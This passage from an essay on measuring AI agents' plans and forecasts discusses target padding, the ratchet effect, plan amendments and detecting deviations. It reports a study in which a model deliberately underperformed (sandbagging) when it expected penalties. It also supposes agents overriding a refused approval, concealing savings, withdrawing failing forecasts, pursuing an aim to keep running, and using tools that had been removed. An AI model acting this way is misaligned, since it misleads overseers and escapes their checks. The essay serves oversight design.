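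If the factory is uncertain, it can work out whether to raise its target by one more unit. Call the chance of missing the target *q*. If the factory meets the higher target, it earns *b* for a unit that would otherwise have earned *a*, so it gains *b* − *a*. If it falls short, it gains *b* but loses *c*, a net loss of *c* − *b*. It should keep raising the target until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

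(1 − *q*)(*b* − *a*) = *q*(*c* − *b*)

Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*b* − *a*) ÷ (*c* − *a*)

With *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 5, *q* is 1 ÷ 4, so the best target is one the factory has a 25% chance of missing.

If the principal offered the cloud agent these rates for each percentage point cut from the bill, its best target would be 7.5%. The table leaves out the fixed part of the bonus, which doesn't affect the choice.

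| Stated target | Chance of missing it | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 15.00 |
| 7.5% | 25% | 16.25 |
| 10% | 50% | 15.00 |
| 15% | 100% | 5.00 |

If the agent earned nothing for a higher target (*b* = 0), it would do best to state the lowest figure the principal would accept. With the bonus for ambition, the agent gives up some reward when it sets a low target.

A principal who knows the three rates can also use the target as a forecast. A stated target of 7.5% means that the agent sees a 25% chance of a smaller cut. To get the agent's median estimate instead, the principal can set *b* halfway between *a* and *c*, which makes the chance of a miss 50%. The interval score for ranges, described earlier, works the same way.

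Weitzman recommends setting the rates in proportion to what the results are worth. The rate *b* should reflect the value of a unit that others could plan on, *a* should reflect the value of an unexpected unit, and *c* should reflect the harm from an unexpected shortfall. If the finance department will spend the promised savings before they arrive, *c* should be high, which will lead the agent to promise less.

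The formula assumes that the factory cares only about its average bonus. A factory that dislikes risk will choose a lower target, so the planners know only that its chance of a miss is at most 25%. If the principal will shut an agent down after one bad miss, the agent might also choose a cautious target, because a slightly higher bonus can't make up for being shut down.

The formula also assumes that the factory can't affect its output. Weitzman then considers a factory that can make up a shortfall by working harder. If the extra work for each unit is equivalent to losing 3, which is less than the penalty of 5, the factory will always make up the shortfall. The 3 then replaces *c* in the formula, so the factory chooses a target that it has a 50% chance of missing with ordinary effort. The cloud agent would state 10% and search harder if it was falling behind. It would stop searching once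 it reached 10%, because the extra work for another point would be equivalent to losing 3 and the reward would be only 1.

### When good results raise the next target

Weitzman's formula covers a single period. Over several periods, a planner usually considers the last result when setting the next target. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this practice almost universal in economic planning. This practice gives a factory a reason to hold back, because a good result now earns a reward but makes later targets harder. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

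Suppose the cloud agent could again cut costs by between 5% and 15% in each later period, and the principal makes each result the next target. If the agent finds a 14% saving in a lucky fortnight and makes all of it, it has only a 10% chance of reaching the next target. If it stops at 8%, it has a 70% chance, and it can keep the other savings it found for a period when it needs them. The principal would think the agent reliable and never learn of the savings it delayed.

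A low stated target and deliberately weak results are separate problems. The Soviet bonus dealt with the first but only eased the second. Planners meant to fix each year's figures at the start of a five-year plan, so a good result would not raise targets for a long time and factories had less reason to hold back. Weitzman still expected factories to suspect that conspicuous success would bring a heavier burden later. Grigoriadis, in lecture slides on the scheme, says it didn't work in practice because planners did raise the target in the next period.

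Check-ins every two weeks give the principal many more chances to do the same. Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied the ratchet effect in a similar arrangement, where a principal hires an agent on short contracts and revises the terms after seeing the first period's results. The agent knows its own ability and the principal doesn't, so the principal can use a good first result to judge how much more to demand.

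People hold back in this way in laboratory experiments. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found a substantial ratchet effect without competition in the labour market, but competition nearly eliminated it. Depew reported another experiment in which the effect returned when workers could communicate with one another.

The evidence from real firms is less certain. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, showed that the tests in earlier research could indicate a ratchet effect among managers where none existed.

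A principal could try to use competition by inviting several agents to bid for a job. But an AI agent normally can't leave for a better offer, so the market would differ from the one in the experiments. Copies of the same model might also all set easy targets without communicating, because they reason alike.

A simpler remedy is for the principal to fix the targets, or the rule for changing them, for the next several months. The principal then has to resist raising them after the agent does well for two weeks. If the principal has broken such a promise before and the agent can read the record, the agent has good reason to expect another broken promise.

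### What managers do to meet their numbers

Company managers face a similar choice when they publish earnings forecasts. They can set a low forecast, or set a higher one and later adjust the result.

Kasznik (1999) predicted that managers who forecast annual earnings would adjust their reported earnings towards the forecast, for fear of lawsuits and a loss of reputation. The study found that when earnings would have fallen short of the forecast, firms made accounting choices that raised reported earnings. Such choices can be legal, for example when a firm changes its estimate of how many customers won't pay.

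But forecasting is not always associated with more of this behaviour. Call, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management*, compared firms that issued quarterly forecasts with similar firms that didn't. The forecasting firms adjusted their accounts less, and regular forecasters did so less than occasional ones. This may be because a public forecast makes it easier for shareholders to check the accounts, or because managers who have already talked investors' expectations down have less need to adjust the result. Firms chose whether to forecast, so the comparison can't show what would happen if they were required to, as an agent is when its principal asks for a forecast at a check-in.

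Managers can also meet a target by changing how they run the business. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said they would delay a new project, even at a small cost to the firm's value.

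The survey also described a profitable project that would reduce the current quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. On average, the executives put the chance that their firm would go ahead at 80% if it could still meet analysts' expectations of $1.90. If the project would take earnings from $1.90 to $1.80, the average fell to 59%.

In the interviews, most executives said they gave analysts a lower figure than their internal target. Some preferred to beat expectations only slightly, because a big success might lead investors to "ratchet up" what they expected next. They would rather save the excess for a later quarter. Executives also described lower-level managers who built cushions into their budgets and earned a reputation for avoiding surprises.

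These figures show what executives said they would do, and only about one in ten of those invited took part. The main targets in the survey were analysts' expectations and the previous year's earnings. The executives hadn't set these targets themselves, although four in five firms guided analysts to some degree.

When one way of meeting expectations becomes riskier, managers may turn to another. Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World*, found that after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, managers relied less on accounting adjustments and more on guiding analysts' expectations. If a principal audits an agent's results more strictly, the agent might likewise set itself lower targets.

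Jensen proposes keeping targets out of pay altogether. In a typical bonus plan, a manager gets no bonus below about 80% of the budget, a lump sum on reaching that level, and more for each further gain up to a cap at about 120%. A manager just below the lower limit has a strong reason to bring sales forward. One equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and finished them there at great expense so it could record the sales in time. A manager who is sure to miss the lower limit, or who has reached the cap, has a reason to push sales into the next year.

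If pay rises in a straight line with results, the target has no effect on pay, so managers have no financial reason to lie about what they can achieve. This is equivalent to setting the three rates in the Soviet scheme equal. But managers then also gain nothing by estimating carefully. Weitzman objected to dropping targets because other people need to know in advance what a factory will deliver. Jensen would keep budgets for that purpose and expects managers to prepare them more honestly once pay no longer depends on them, but admits that evidence on the cost of the present system is limited.

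An AI agent's principal could combine the two ideas by rewarding savings linearly and adding a reward for accurate forecasts. The forecast reward has to stay small for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Does an AI agent have a stake in its score?

Managers want bonuses and fear losing their jobs. A language model has no salary, and its score at a check-in doesn't by itself change the model. But the score can influence its behaviour through training, renewal decisions or instructions.

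A developer might train agents by rewarding them for meeting targets they set themselves. This would reinforce low targets, because agents meet them more often, even if no agent planned to deceive anyone. The small models that learned to give up when their reward was only a Brier score show how easily training can produce this kind of result. An agent trained this way might keep setting low targets when it works for a principal who offers no reward.

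Choosing which agents to renew can have a similar effect, because a principal who keeps the agents that miss the fewest targets will tend to keep those that promise least.

Instructions can give a model a stake in its results by telling it what will follow from them. In a review of earlier research, *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models respond to whether others can observe them and to contracts. In one experiment it describes, models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to what economic theory predicts. In another, a model's earlier training sometimes overrode what the immediate user wanted.

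Some models understate their ability, or "sandbag", if they expect a high score to have bad consequences. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which each question came with a note saying that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, deliberately underperformed on 43% of the questions. In many other cases it doubted that the test was real and answered honestly. After the researchers fine-tuned it on invented documents to make it believe that the test had real consequences and that the researchers would penalise high scores, it underperformed on 96% of the questions.

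A principal who tells an agent that good results will bring harder targets also gives it a reason to do worse. But being judged dangerous is a much more serious consequence than getting a harder target, and the test involved one model answering questions, not choosing its own targets over many weeks. No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models set low targets when they expect a penalty for missing them, or hold back when good results raise the next target.

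*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested how people and five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose goals when there is no such penalty. People gradually explored the task and learned to achieve different goals. Most of the models either kept using a single solution they had found or performed surprisingly poorly. An agent that chooses its own targets might therefore keep listing familiar work, such as switching off unused servers, even if it isn't trying to protect its score.

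So far, agents have shown more overconfidence than caution about whether they will succeed. The agents in *AgentTime* overestimated how long tasks would take them, but they had nothing obvious to gain from this, so they may not have been padding their forecasts deliberately. A principal should therefore be slow to assume that a cautious forecast is a trick.

### How to tell whether a target is too low

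An agent's record can reveal padding if the principal knows how often it should miss. Under the rates of 1, 2 and 5, an agent that cares only about its average bonus should miss about a quarter of its targets. If it meets 20 in a row, it is probably setting them too low or making up every shortfall, since the chance of doing so by luck is about 0.3% (0.75^20) if the results are independent. Results that are nearly always just above the target are another warning sign, because they suggest the agent stops work or saves gains for later once it reaches the target.

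Results alone may not show that a model is deliberately underperforming. Psychologists can sometimes use a multiple-choice test to catch people who fake memory problems, because someone who avoids the right answers scores worse than someone who guesses. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this idea on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so this kind of test is a poor way to catch them.

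A principal can test whether an AI agent sets itself easy targets by running two sets of copies with the same information about the job, which would be impossible with a human manager. One set is told that missed targets will count against the agent, and the other that the principal will use the figure only for planning. If the first set states an average saving of 6% and the second states 10%, the penalty has probably lowered the stated figure by about four percentage points. Each set should include several copies, since a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Both sets should also be asked the same question, because a target and a forecast could differ even if every copy is honest.

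## What should happen to the score when the plan has to change?

Sometimes an agent should depart from its plan because the facts the plan relied on have changed. Suppose the cloud agent asks the database team for approval, and the team refuses at the end of the fifth day. The team explains that 12 of the 40 jobs use a database that can't move until next month. The agent could stop and report the refusal, or it could ignore the team, move all the jobs and switch off the old servers.

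Under the plan-compliance formula described earlier, an agent that stops when the team refuses has carried out two of the five planned steps and scores 0.54, while one that overrides the refusal has carried out four and scores 0.86. A principal who penalises every departure from the plan therefore encourages agents to continue with plans that no longer make sense.

Excusing every departure doesn't work either, because the agent could rewrite its plan on the last day to list whatever it had done and score a perfect 1. The principal would learn no more from that plan than from a report written after the work.

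### When is a plan worth reopening?

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), describes an intention as a commitment that people normally don't reconsider. People need such commitments because deliberation takes time and they have to coordinate their plans with each other and with other people's. If the cloud agent rethought the move every hour, it would get little done, and the database team couldn't arrange its own work around the agent's.

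Donald Davidson, another philosopher, had compared an intention to an interim report. He thought people have no general reason to act on an intention once their view of the situation proves wrong. Bratman replies that this overlooks the effort of reopening a decision. He argues that someone who learns that the planned action is impossible has to reconsider, while someone who finds another reason in favour of it can carry on.

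Much news falls between these extremes. In Bratman's example, a theatre-goer arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected but are still affordable. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if the benefit of a new choice outweighs the time and effort of the review and any disruption to other plans. If the cloud agent would spend three hours on a review to find a route that saves one hour, it should keep its plan.

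An agent usually can't know how much it would gain from reviewing its plan until it has done the review. Bratman therefore says that people rely on habits about when to reconsider, which are reasonable if they work well enough over the long run. Following a plan can then be reasonable even when a review would have overturned it. The case is much easier when an approval is refused, because the agent can no longer carry out a step that the rest of the plan depends on.

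Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, sketched a design for a software agent whose plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do. The agent ignores options that conflict with its current plan unless an override lets them through. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that the override has to take less reasoning than full deliberation, since otherwise the agent could deliberate from scratch every time. Because it takes less reasoning, the override will sometimes be wrong about which options to let through.

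Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider its plan when a conflicting option looks good enough on some measure that takes almost no effort to check. For the cloud agent, that measure could be the provider's listed price. If a new type of server costs 30% less, the agent should consider it, but it might still keep the old plan after working out how long another move would take.

A language model can write a new plan in seconds, so limited time is a weaker reason for it to keep its original plan. Coordination is still a good reason, because the people who rely on the plan can't adjust as quickly as the agent can rewrite it.

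### How often should an agent review its plan?

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used simulated agents to test how often an agent should reconsider its plan. The agents moved around a grid and scored points by reaching holes, which appeared and disappeared. Planning a route took time that an agent could have spent moving. A bold agent followed each route to the end before planning again, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the grid changed and how long planning took, then compared the agents' scores.

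Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time on reviews that rarely changed anything. Cautious agents did better when the grid changed quickly and planning took little time, because bold ones kept walking towards holes that had already disappeared. Longer planning times made frequent review less worthwhile. Bold agents also improved if they replanned as soon as their target disappeared.

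A rough calculation applies this trade-off to check-ins. Suppose a review costs *c* days of work, and something overturns the plan once every *m* days on average. If the agent reviews its plan every *T* days, it will spend about *T* ÷ 2 days on an outdated plan before noticing. The average loss per day is then

*c* ÷ *T* + *T* ÷ 2*m*

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*cm*). If the agent takes a tenth of a day to review its plan, and the plan goes out of date every 20 days, it should review the plan every two days. A check-in with the principal might take 16 times as long, so the best interval for check-ins would be eight days. If plans went out of date four times as often, both intervals would halve.

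The agent should therefore review its plan more often than the principal does, and a principal in a fast-changing business should hold more check-ins. The calculation assumes that working on an outdated plan only wastes time. If it could also cause damage, the intervals should be shorter. An event that makes a step impossible should prompt an immediate review. The bold agents likewise did better when they reacted to a target disappearing.

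Findings differ on how often language models should replan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on a search through a partly hidden network and on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In both, the model did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency, rather than before every action or never. The games paused while it planned, so lost time doesn't explain why planning before every action hurt its performance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning makes an agent unstable, for example by causing it to switch back and forth between goals.

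*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite result for a smaller Llama model on BabyAI, a set of simple simulated tasks. The model's success rate was about 15% lower, and its routes were longer, when it updated its plan every five steps instead of at every step. But PilotRL's training method updates the plan at every step, which may have put less frequent updates at a disadvantage. Neither study shows how often an agent should replan during two weeks of office work.

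A revised plan may look worse to a reviewer and still work better. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents wrote plans for tasks on websites, explored the sites and then planned again. Perfect matches between the agents' plain-English plans and human ones fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agents completed significantly more of the goals within each task. When the agents wrote plans in a formal planning language, the share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. A principal should therefore judge a new plan partly by what the agent has learned since the old one, but also check whether the new plan leaves out an important step.

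### Agreeing on changes before the work starts

The principal and the agent can settle some changes in advance by adding branches to the plan. A branch commits the agent to a course of action if a named event occurs. In a guide for psychologists, Willroth and Atherton (2024) similarly recommend that researchers register a decision tree before they see the data.

The cloud agent could have filed this branch: "If the database team refuses, leave the jobs that use its database, move the others, and switch off only empty servers." After the refusal, it could move the other 28 jobs without waiting for the principal. At the next check-in, the principal would compare the agent's actions with the branch, so the agent would lose no marks for leaving 12 jobs behind.

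Five events that may or may not happen can combine in 32 ways, so the agent should write branches only for events that are fairly likely or would do serious harm. Other people should also be able to verify each branch's condition, because the agent could use a branch that began "if the move proves impractical" whenever it liked.

Small changes don't need branches, because the principal can set limits within which the agent may vary its plan. The cloud agent might be free to move jobs in a different order, finish a step up to two days late or spend up to $100 on a temporary server. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes a numerical limit of this kind for agents in simulated environments. The system measures how much the environment has changed since the agent made its plan, and discards the plan once the change reaches a set threshold.

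Limits of this size wouldn't cover the refusal, since leaving out 12 jobs changes both the scope of the work and the likely savings. The limits should also apply to the total change since the agent filed its plan. Otherwise the agent could delay a step by two days, then by another two, without ever exceeding the limit.

Finally, the principal can list actions that always need approval. If the list includes moving any job that uses the database, the agent can't get around the refusal by following a branch or rewriting its plan. The list prevents the most harmful response but doesn't settle what the agent should do instead, so it works best with a branch. It should be short, because an agent may sit idle while it waits for each answer.

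### Amending the plan during the work

If nobody foresaw the refusal, the agent will have to propose an amendment, a dated change made before the result it concerns is known. Willroth and Atherton similarly advise that researchers may update a registered plan while the results are unknown, but afterwards should leave the plan alone and report the deviation in the article.

Willroth and Atherton also provide a standard table for reporting deviations. Researchers copy the original wording, describe the change, give its type, reason and timing, and explain how it might affect a reader's conclusions. The cloud agent could report its amendment in much the same form.

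| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original wording | Move the rest |
| Change | Move 28 jobs and leave 12 on the old servers |
| Type | Scope of the work |
| Reason | The database team refused approval (message attached) |
| Timing | Start of day 6, before any bill for the period |
| Effect on forecasts | The chance of an 8% saving falls from 70% to 30%, and not all 40 jobs will move |

The table for researchers has a separate part for "unregistered steps", which are decisions that the plan didn't cover or left vague. The cloud agent could report its new backup schedule there.

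The timing of an amendment is harder to judge for an agent than for a scientist, who may see all the data on one day. If the provider updates its charges daily, the cloud agent has seen almost the whole bill by day 13. An amendment on that day would come before the final result but would hardly be a forecast. The agent should therefore state which figures it had seen when it made the change, and the principal can check this against the log.

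An agent will report its changes only if it loses less by disclosing them than by concealing them. Willroth and Atherton surveyed 34 of the 170 psychology journal editors they had invited. The editors rated how a deviation from the plan would affect their view of an article, from 1 (a significant negative impact) to 5 (a significant positive one). The average was 3.3 if the deviation was disclosed and 1.3 if a reviewer discovered it instead. These are opinions about imagined cases, and the audits described earlier found that many researchers still didn't disclose their changes.

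*Psychological Science* has since stopped awarding its pre-registration badge. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* reports that authors must now state which parts of a study they registered and whether they departed from the plan. The journal's editor, Simine Vazire, said that deviating from a plan can be much better than sticking to it. Vazire also wants reviewers to examine unregistered studies as carefully as registered ones, because researchers would otherwise have a reason not to register.

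### Does the change make success easier?

Even a fully disclosed amendment can make a forecast less informative. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Lakens judges a deviation partly by whether it makes the test more or less severe, in the sense described earlier. A deviation can also make the conclusion more valid, for instance when researchers correct a mistake in the plan or find that one of its assumptions was false.

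If the cloud agent lowers its target from 8% to 3% after the refusal, the new target may be sensible, but reaching it is less impressive. Suppose instead that the agent finds a one-off charge in the two weeks it was using for comparison. With the charge included, the bill would seem to fall even if the agent did nothing. Amending the plan to exclude the charge makes the 8% target harder to reach, and therefore makes the test more severe.

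Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, objects that a test's severity becomes impossible to judge once researchers may change their plans in response to the data. By the definition Lakens uses, a test is severe if it would rarely pass a false claim over many repetitions of the whole procedure. But nobody knows how many changes researchers would make in those repetitions, or how many false claims would pass as a result. Rubin concludes that a plan that allows such changes is no more transparent than having no plan.

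This objection is strongest when an agent changes its target after seeing part of the bill. It is weaker when the change follows an outside event such as the refusal, and a branch avoids most of the problem because it fixes the response beforehand. A principal also has an advantage over the readers of a single study, because an agent that files 26 statements a year repeats the procedure. The principal can count how often the agent makes changes and check whether they usually make success easier.

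Rubin also argues that the philosopher Karl Popper understood severity differently. Popper compared the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true with its probability on background knowledge alone. If an 8% saving has a 70% chance under the agent's theory of what drives the bill and a 20% chance on background knowledge alone, the ratio is 3.5, whether the agent stated its theory before or after the result. This ratio may be enough for someone who wants to know what drives the bill, but a principal who wants to know how well the agent forecasts needs to know when it made the prediction.

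Project managers have a similar difficulty with re-baselining. A baseline is the approved scope, schedule and budget against which they measure progress, and re-baselining replaces it with a new approved version. This can be justified, since after the refusal it would be pointless to measure the cloud agent's daily progress against a plan to move 40 jobs. But a manager who re-baselines every time a project slips will always appear to be on schedule.

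American law guards against this for major weapons programmes. Under the Nunn–McCurdy Act, the Department of Defense must notify Congress if the cost per unit rises by at least 15% over the current baseline or 30% over the original one. Without the second limit, a programme could overrun by 14% three times, with a new baseline after each overrun, and its unit cost would rise by 48% without ever reaching the 15% limit. A principal can similarly keep both plans and report that the cloud agent moved all 28 jobs in its amended plan and 28 of the 40 in its original one.

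### What happens to the forecasts?

The cloud agent's original 70% forecast should already have allowed for a refusal. Suppose it thought the database team had an 80% chance of approving the move. It gave the 8% saving an 80% chance with approval and a 30% chance without it, so its overall forecast was

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

The team refuses, and the bill falls by 4%.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
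|---|---|---|---|
| The team approves the move | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| The bill falls by at least 8% | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| The bill falls by at least 8% if the team approves | 80% | Unknown | None |
| The bill falls by at least 8% if the team refuses | 30% | No | 0.09 |

The principal can't score the forecast that assumed approval, because nobody will find out what the bill would have been. That does little harm here, since the agent also made a forecast for refusal and didn't choose which of the two would apply.

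The problem is worse when the agent controls the condition. Suppose an agent makes ten forecasts at 80%, each about what will follow if it takes a certain action. If it took all ten actions, six forecasts would come true and four would fail, a hit rate of 60%. But it notices that three of the four are going badly and changes course before taking those actions. The principal can now score only seven forecasts, six of which are hits. The hit rate rises to 86%, which makes an overconfident agent appear well calibrated, and the mean Brier score improves from 0.28 to 0.13.

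Abandoning an action that is likely to fail is often good judgement, but it keeps failures off the agent's record as effectively as deliberate deception would.

One remedy is to score the original forecasts anyway, since whether the bill fell by 8% can be checked even if the plan changed. This is fair over many forecasts, because an honest agent lowers its probability to allow for the chance that its plans will change. But if a miss counts heavily against the agent, it has a reason to ignore the refusal and move all the jobs. The principal should therefore use these scores mainly to correct later forecasts, and record the refusal beside the miss.

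Some forecasts can't be settled this way. If the agent forecasts that moving the database will take under three hours and the move never happens, there is no duration to measure. The agent can avoid this by adding a second forecast, that the database will be moved to a new server by day 14 and the move will take under three hours. If the move doesn't happen, the second forecast is wrong.

The principal can also score the original and amended forecasts side by side. After the refusal, the agent lowers its forecast of an 8% saving from 70% to 30%, which improves its Brier score from 0.49 to 0.09. The principal shouldn't replace the old score with the new one, because the later forecast was easier to make. Forecasting tournaments often deal with this by scoring the forecast that stands on each day and averaging the results. The agent held its first forecast for five days and its second for nine,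 so its average is 0.23. Had it amended at the end of day 11, the average would have been 0.40. The agent therefore gains by updating promptly, but the first five days still count.

If a forecast really has no result, the principal should at least report the withdrawal rate. In the example with ten forecasts, that would be "six hits out of seven, three withdrawn". The true hit rate could then be anywhere from 60%, if all three withdrawn forecasts would have failed, to 90%, if all three would have come true. If the principal can find out what happened to the withdrawn forecasts, they can also check whether the agent tended to withdraw failures. If all three failed, for example, an agent that picked three of the ten at random would have had only a 3.3% chance of picking three of the four failures.

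Sometimes the principal cancels the work, for instance because the firm decides to keep its old servers. It would be unfair to count the cancelled forecasts as the agent's withdrawals, so the principal should list them separately. The list should also show who suggested the cancellation, since the agent could avoid a likely miss by persuading the principal to cancel.

### A system that stops when a prediction fails

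*Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes software that makes an agent reconsider when one of its predictions fails. Kepler plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives an agent unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal. The agent writes a program that models how a game works, then submits a series of moves. Before each move, Kepler uses the model to predict what the screen will show next. If the prediction is wrong, Kepler cancels the remaining moves and shows the agent the mismatch.

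With Claude Opus 5 as the agent, Kepler scored 100 on all 25 public games. The score covers only the final attempt at each game, after extensive practice, and it doesn't show that cancelling failed plans helped. Wu tried to compare Kepler with a version that lacked most of its tools, but all six agents in the comparison found the missing tools on the computer and used them. Four systems for the benchmark interrupt failed plans, but Wu notes that this doesn't prove that interrupting plans makes the systems more reliable.

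Kepler also lets an agent continue with a mistaken plan as long as it doesn't predict anything. If the agent's model makes no prediction about a move, Kepler carries out the move and labels it "unverified". If the model crashes, Kepler gives a warning and carries on. A principal who copied this design would give an agent a reason to leave out the forecasts most likely to fail. It would be safer to require a forecast before each important step and to pause the work if the agent doesn't provide one.

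Too many automatic stops can also lower an agent's score. When Wu added stricter rules to an early version of Kepler, its overall score fell from 97.78 to 94.01, and its score on one game from 82 to 14. Two of the safeguards had conflicting conditions that left the agent unable to continue. Turning some of the hard stops into warnings recovered most of the loss, but Wu made several changes at each stage, so it isn't clear how much each one mattered.

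Kepler can treat any mismatch as proof that the model is wrong because the games follow fixed rules. An agent's forecasts at a check-in are less certain. If the cloud agent made ten independent forecasts at 80% and had to stop after any miss, it would stop 89% of the time even if it were well calibrated. The principal should instead choose a few forecasts whose failure would undermine the rest of the plan, and have the agent stop if one of them fails. For example, the cloud agent might forecast with 98% confidence that the test batch will produce the same output on the new servers as on the old ones. If the outputs differ, the agent should stop before moving anything else.

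Stopping is useful only if the agent then finds out what was wrong. In the game that caused the most trouble, an agent searched about 410 million possible arrangements while its model was missing a rule. The model reproduced 4,655 of the 4,670 recorded changes on the screen, and in its notes the agent attributed the other 15 to the way the game signals that it is over. Recorded animations later revealed the missing rule, and Wu found that earlier records had also contained clues. Wu suggests measuring how long an agent takes to get from a failed prediction to a tested correction, and how many moves and how much computing it uses in the process. A principal could do the same with amendments. If the cloud agent's test batch fails on day 3 and the agent doesn't correct its plan until day 9, the principal can check the log to see what it did in the six days between.

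## What can a reviewer conclude from a deviation?

In its first two weeks, the cloud-bill agent skipped the database team's approval, changed a backup schedule that its plan didn't mention, and cut the bill by less than it forecast. Carelessness could explain all of this, but so could bad luck, sensible adaptation or an undisclosed aim. The principal can narrow the possibilities by considering the plan and the forecast together.

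### Four combinations of plan and forecast

| Plan | Forecast | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Met | Good knowledge of the job, an easy forecast, or luck |
| Kept | Missed | Poor knowledge of the world, badly done steps, or bad luck |
| Not kept | Met | Justified adaptation, a shortcut that happened to work, or an undisclosed aim |
| Not kept | Missed | Poor execution, changed circumstances, or an undisclosed aim |

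If an agent keeps to its plan and misses its forecast, it may have misjudged the world. People who evaluate public programmes call this theory failure, as opposed to implementation failure, where nobody carried out the programme properly. The textbook chapter *Essence of program theory* shows how easy it is to confuse the two. If handing out apples doesn't improve people's health, eating apples may not help, or people may not have eaten them.

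A log can cause the same confusion. It may show that the cloud agent moved a job, but not that it chose a server twice as large as the job needed. The chapter recommends working out which intermediate results a programme has to achieve, so the cloud agent could forecast the size and price of each new server as well as the final bill. If the server forecasts were correct but the bill forecast was wrong, the agent was probably mistaken about what drives the bill.

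Good results may not justify overlooking a broken plan. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes involved a violation, such as misstating the company's policy or inventing a price. A language model judged the runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The violations were also of a company's rules, not the agents' own plans. Cao and colleagues read 131 of the cases themselves and found that some of the successes were accidents caused by flaws in the simulation.

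If an agent abandons its plan and its forecast also proves wrong, the order of events matters. An agent that abandoned its plan on day 3 and ran into trouble on day 8 may have caused the trouble. If the trouble came first, the agent may have been trying to limit the damage.

An agent could have an undisclosed aim under any of the four combinations. If it aims to keep running, it has good reason to follow its visible plan and meet its forecasts, so it may score very well. A reviewer is more likely to find such an aim by examining actions outside the plan.

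Luck is hard to identify from a single result. Amstat News (2026), the American Statistical Association's magazine, compares luck to the residual in a statistical model, which is the part of a result that the prediction doesn't explain. The principal can estimate the size of luck's effect only from many forecasts.

### How much does one deviation show?

Suppose 5% of the periods between check-ins contain a serious, unnoticed problem, such as lost data. Suppose also that the agent deviates from its advance statement in 60% of ordinary periods and 90% of problem periods. These percentages are illustrative, but frequent deviations are realistic, since agents in tests often failed to carry out their own plans in order.

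Out of 1,000 periods, 50 would hide a serious problem, and 45 of those would include a deviation. So would 570 of the 950 ordinary periods. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a period with a deviation hides a serious problem:

(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 0.045 ÷ 0.615 ≈ 7%

The deviation has raised the probability from 5% to only about 7%.

Suppose the agent takes an unlisted action with lasting effects, such as deleting stored files, in 2% of ordinary periods and 40% of periods with a serious problem. If 50 out of 1,000 periods have a serious problem, the agent takes such an action in 19 ordinary periods and 20 problem periods. The probability that a period with such an action has a serious problem is then 20 ÷ 39, or about 51%.

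The strength of the evidence depends on how much more common the deviation is in problem periods than in others. An unlisted action with lasting effects is 20 times as common in those periods, but a deviation of any kind is only 1.5 times as common. If the same problem persisted from one period to the next, the principal would need ordinary deviations in eight periods in a row to have evidence as strong as one unlisted action with lasting effects (1.5^8 ≈ 26). This also assumes that the deviations don't share a harmless cause, such as a badly written plan.

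Real agents also break procedural rules so often that a count of violations alone is uninformative. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score for its results, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%). A common violation was sending the customer a message and using a tool in the same turn, which often made no difference to the outcome. Even if every failed run had included a violation, violations would have been only 1.2 times as common in failed runs as in perfect ones.

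### Weighting deviations by kind

A principal should therefore weight each kind of deviation separately. The rates in this table are again illustrative, and the last column assumes that 5% of periods contain a serious hidden problem.

| Deviation | Ordinary periods | Problem periods | Ratio | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps done in a different order | 30% | 36% | 1.2 | 6% |
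| Any deviation | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Required approval skipped | 5% | 30% | 6 | 24% |
| Unlisted action with lasting effects | 2% | 40% | 20 | 51% |

The cloud agent's skipped approval deserves more weight than a skipped list of jobs, because the approval step would have let someone else stop a mistake. A reviewer can check the log to see whether the agent asked and got no reply or never asked. Asking and then proceeding without an answer is still a deviation, but it is easier to explain as impatience.

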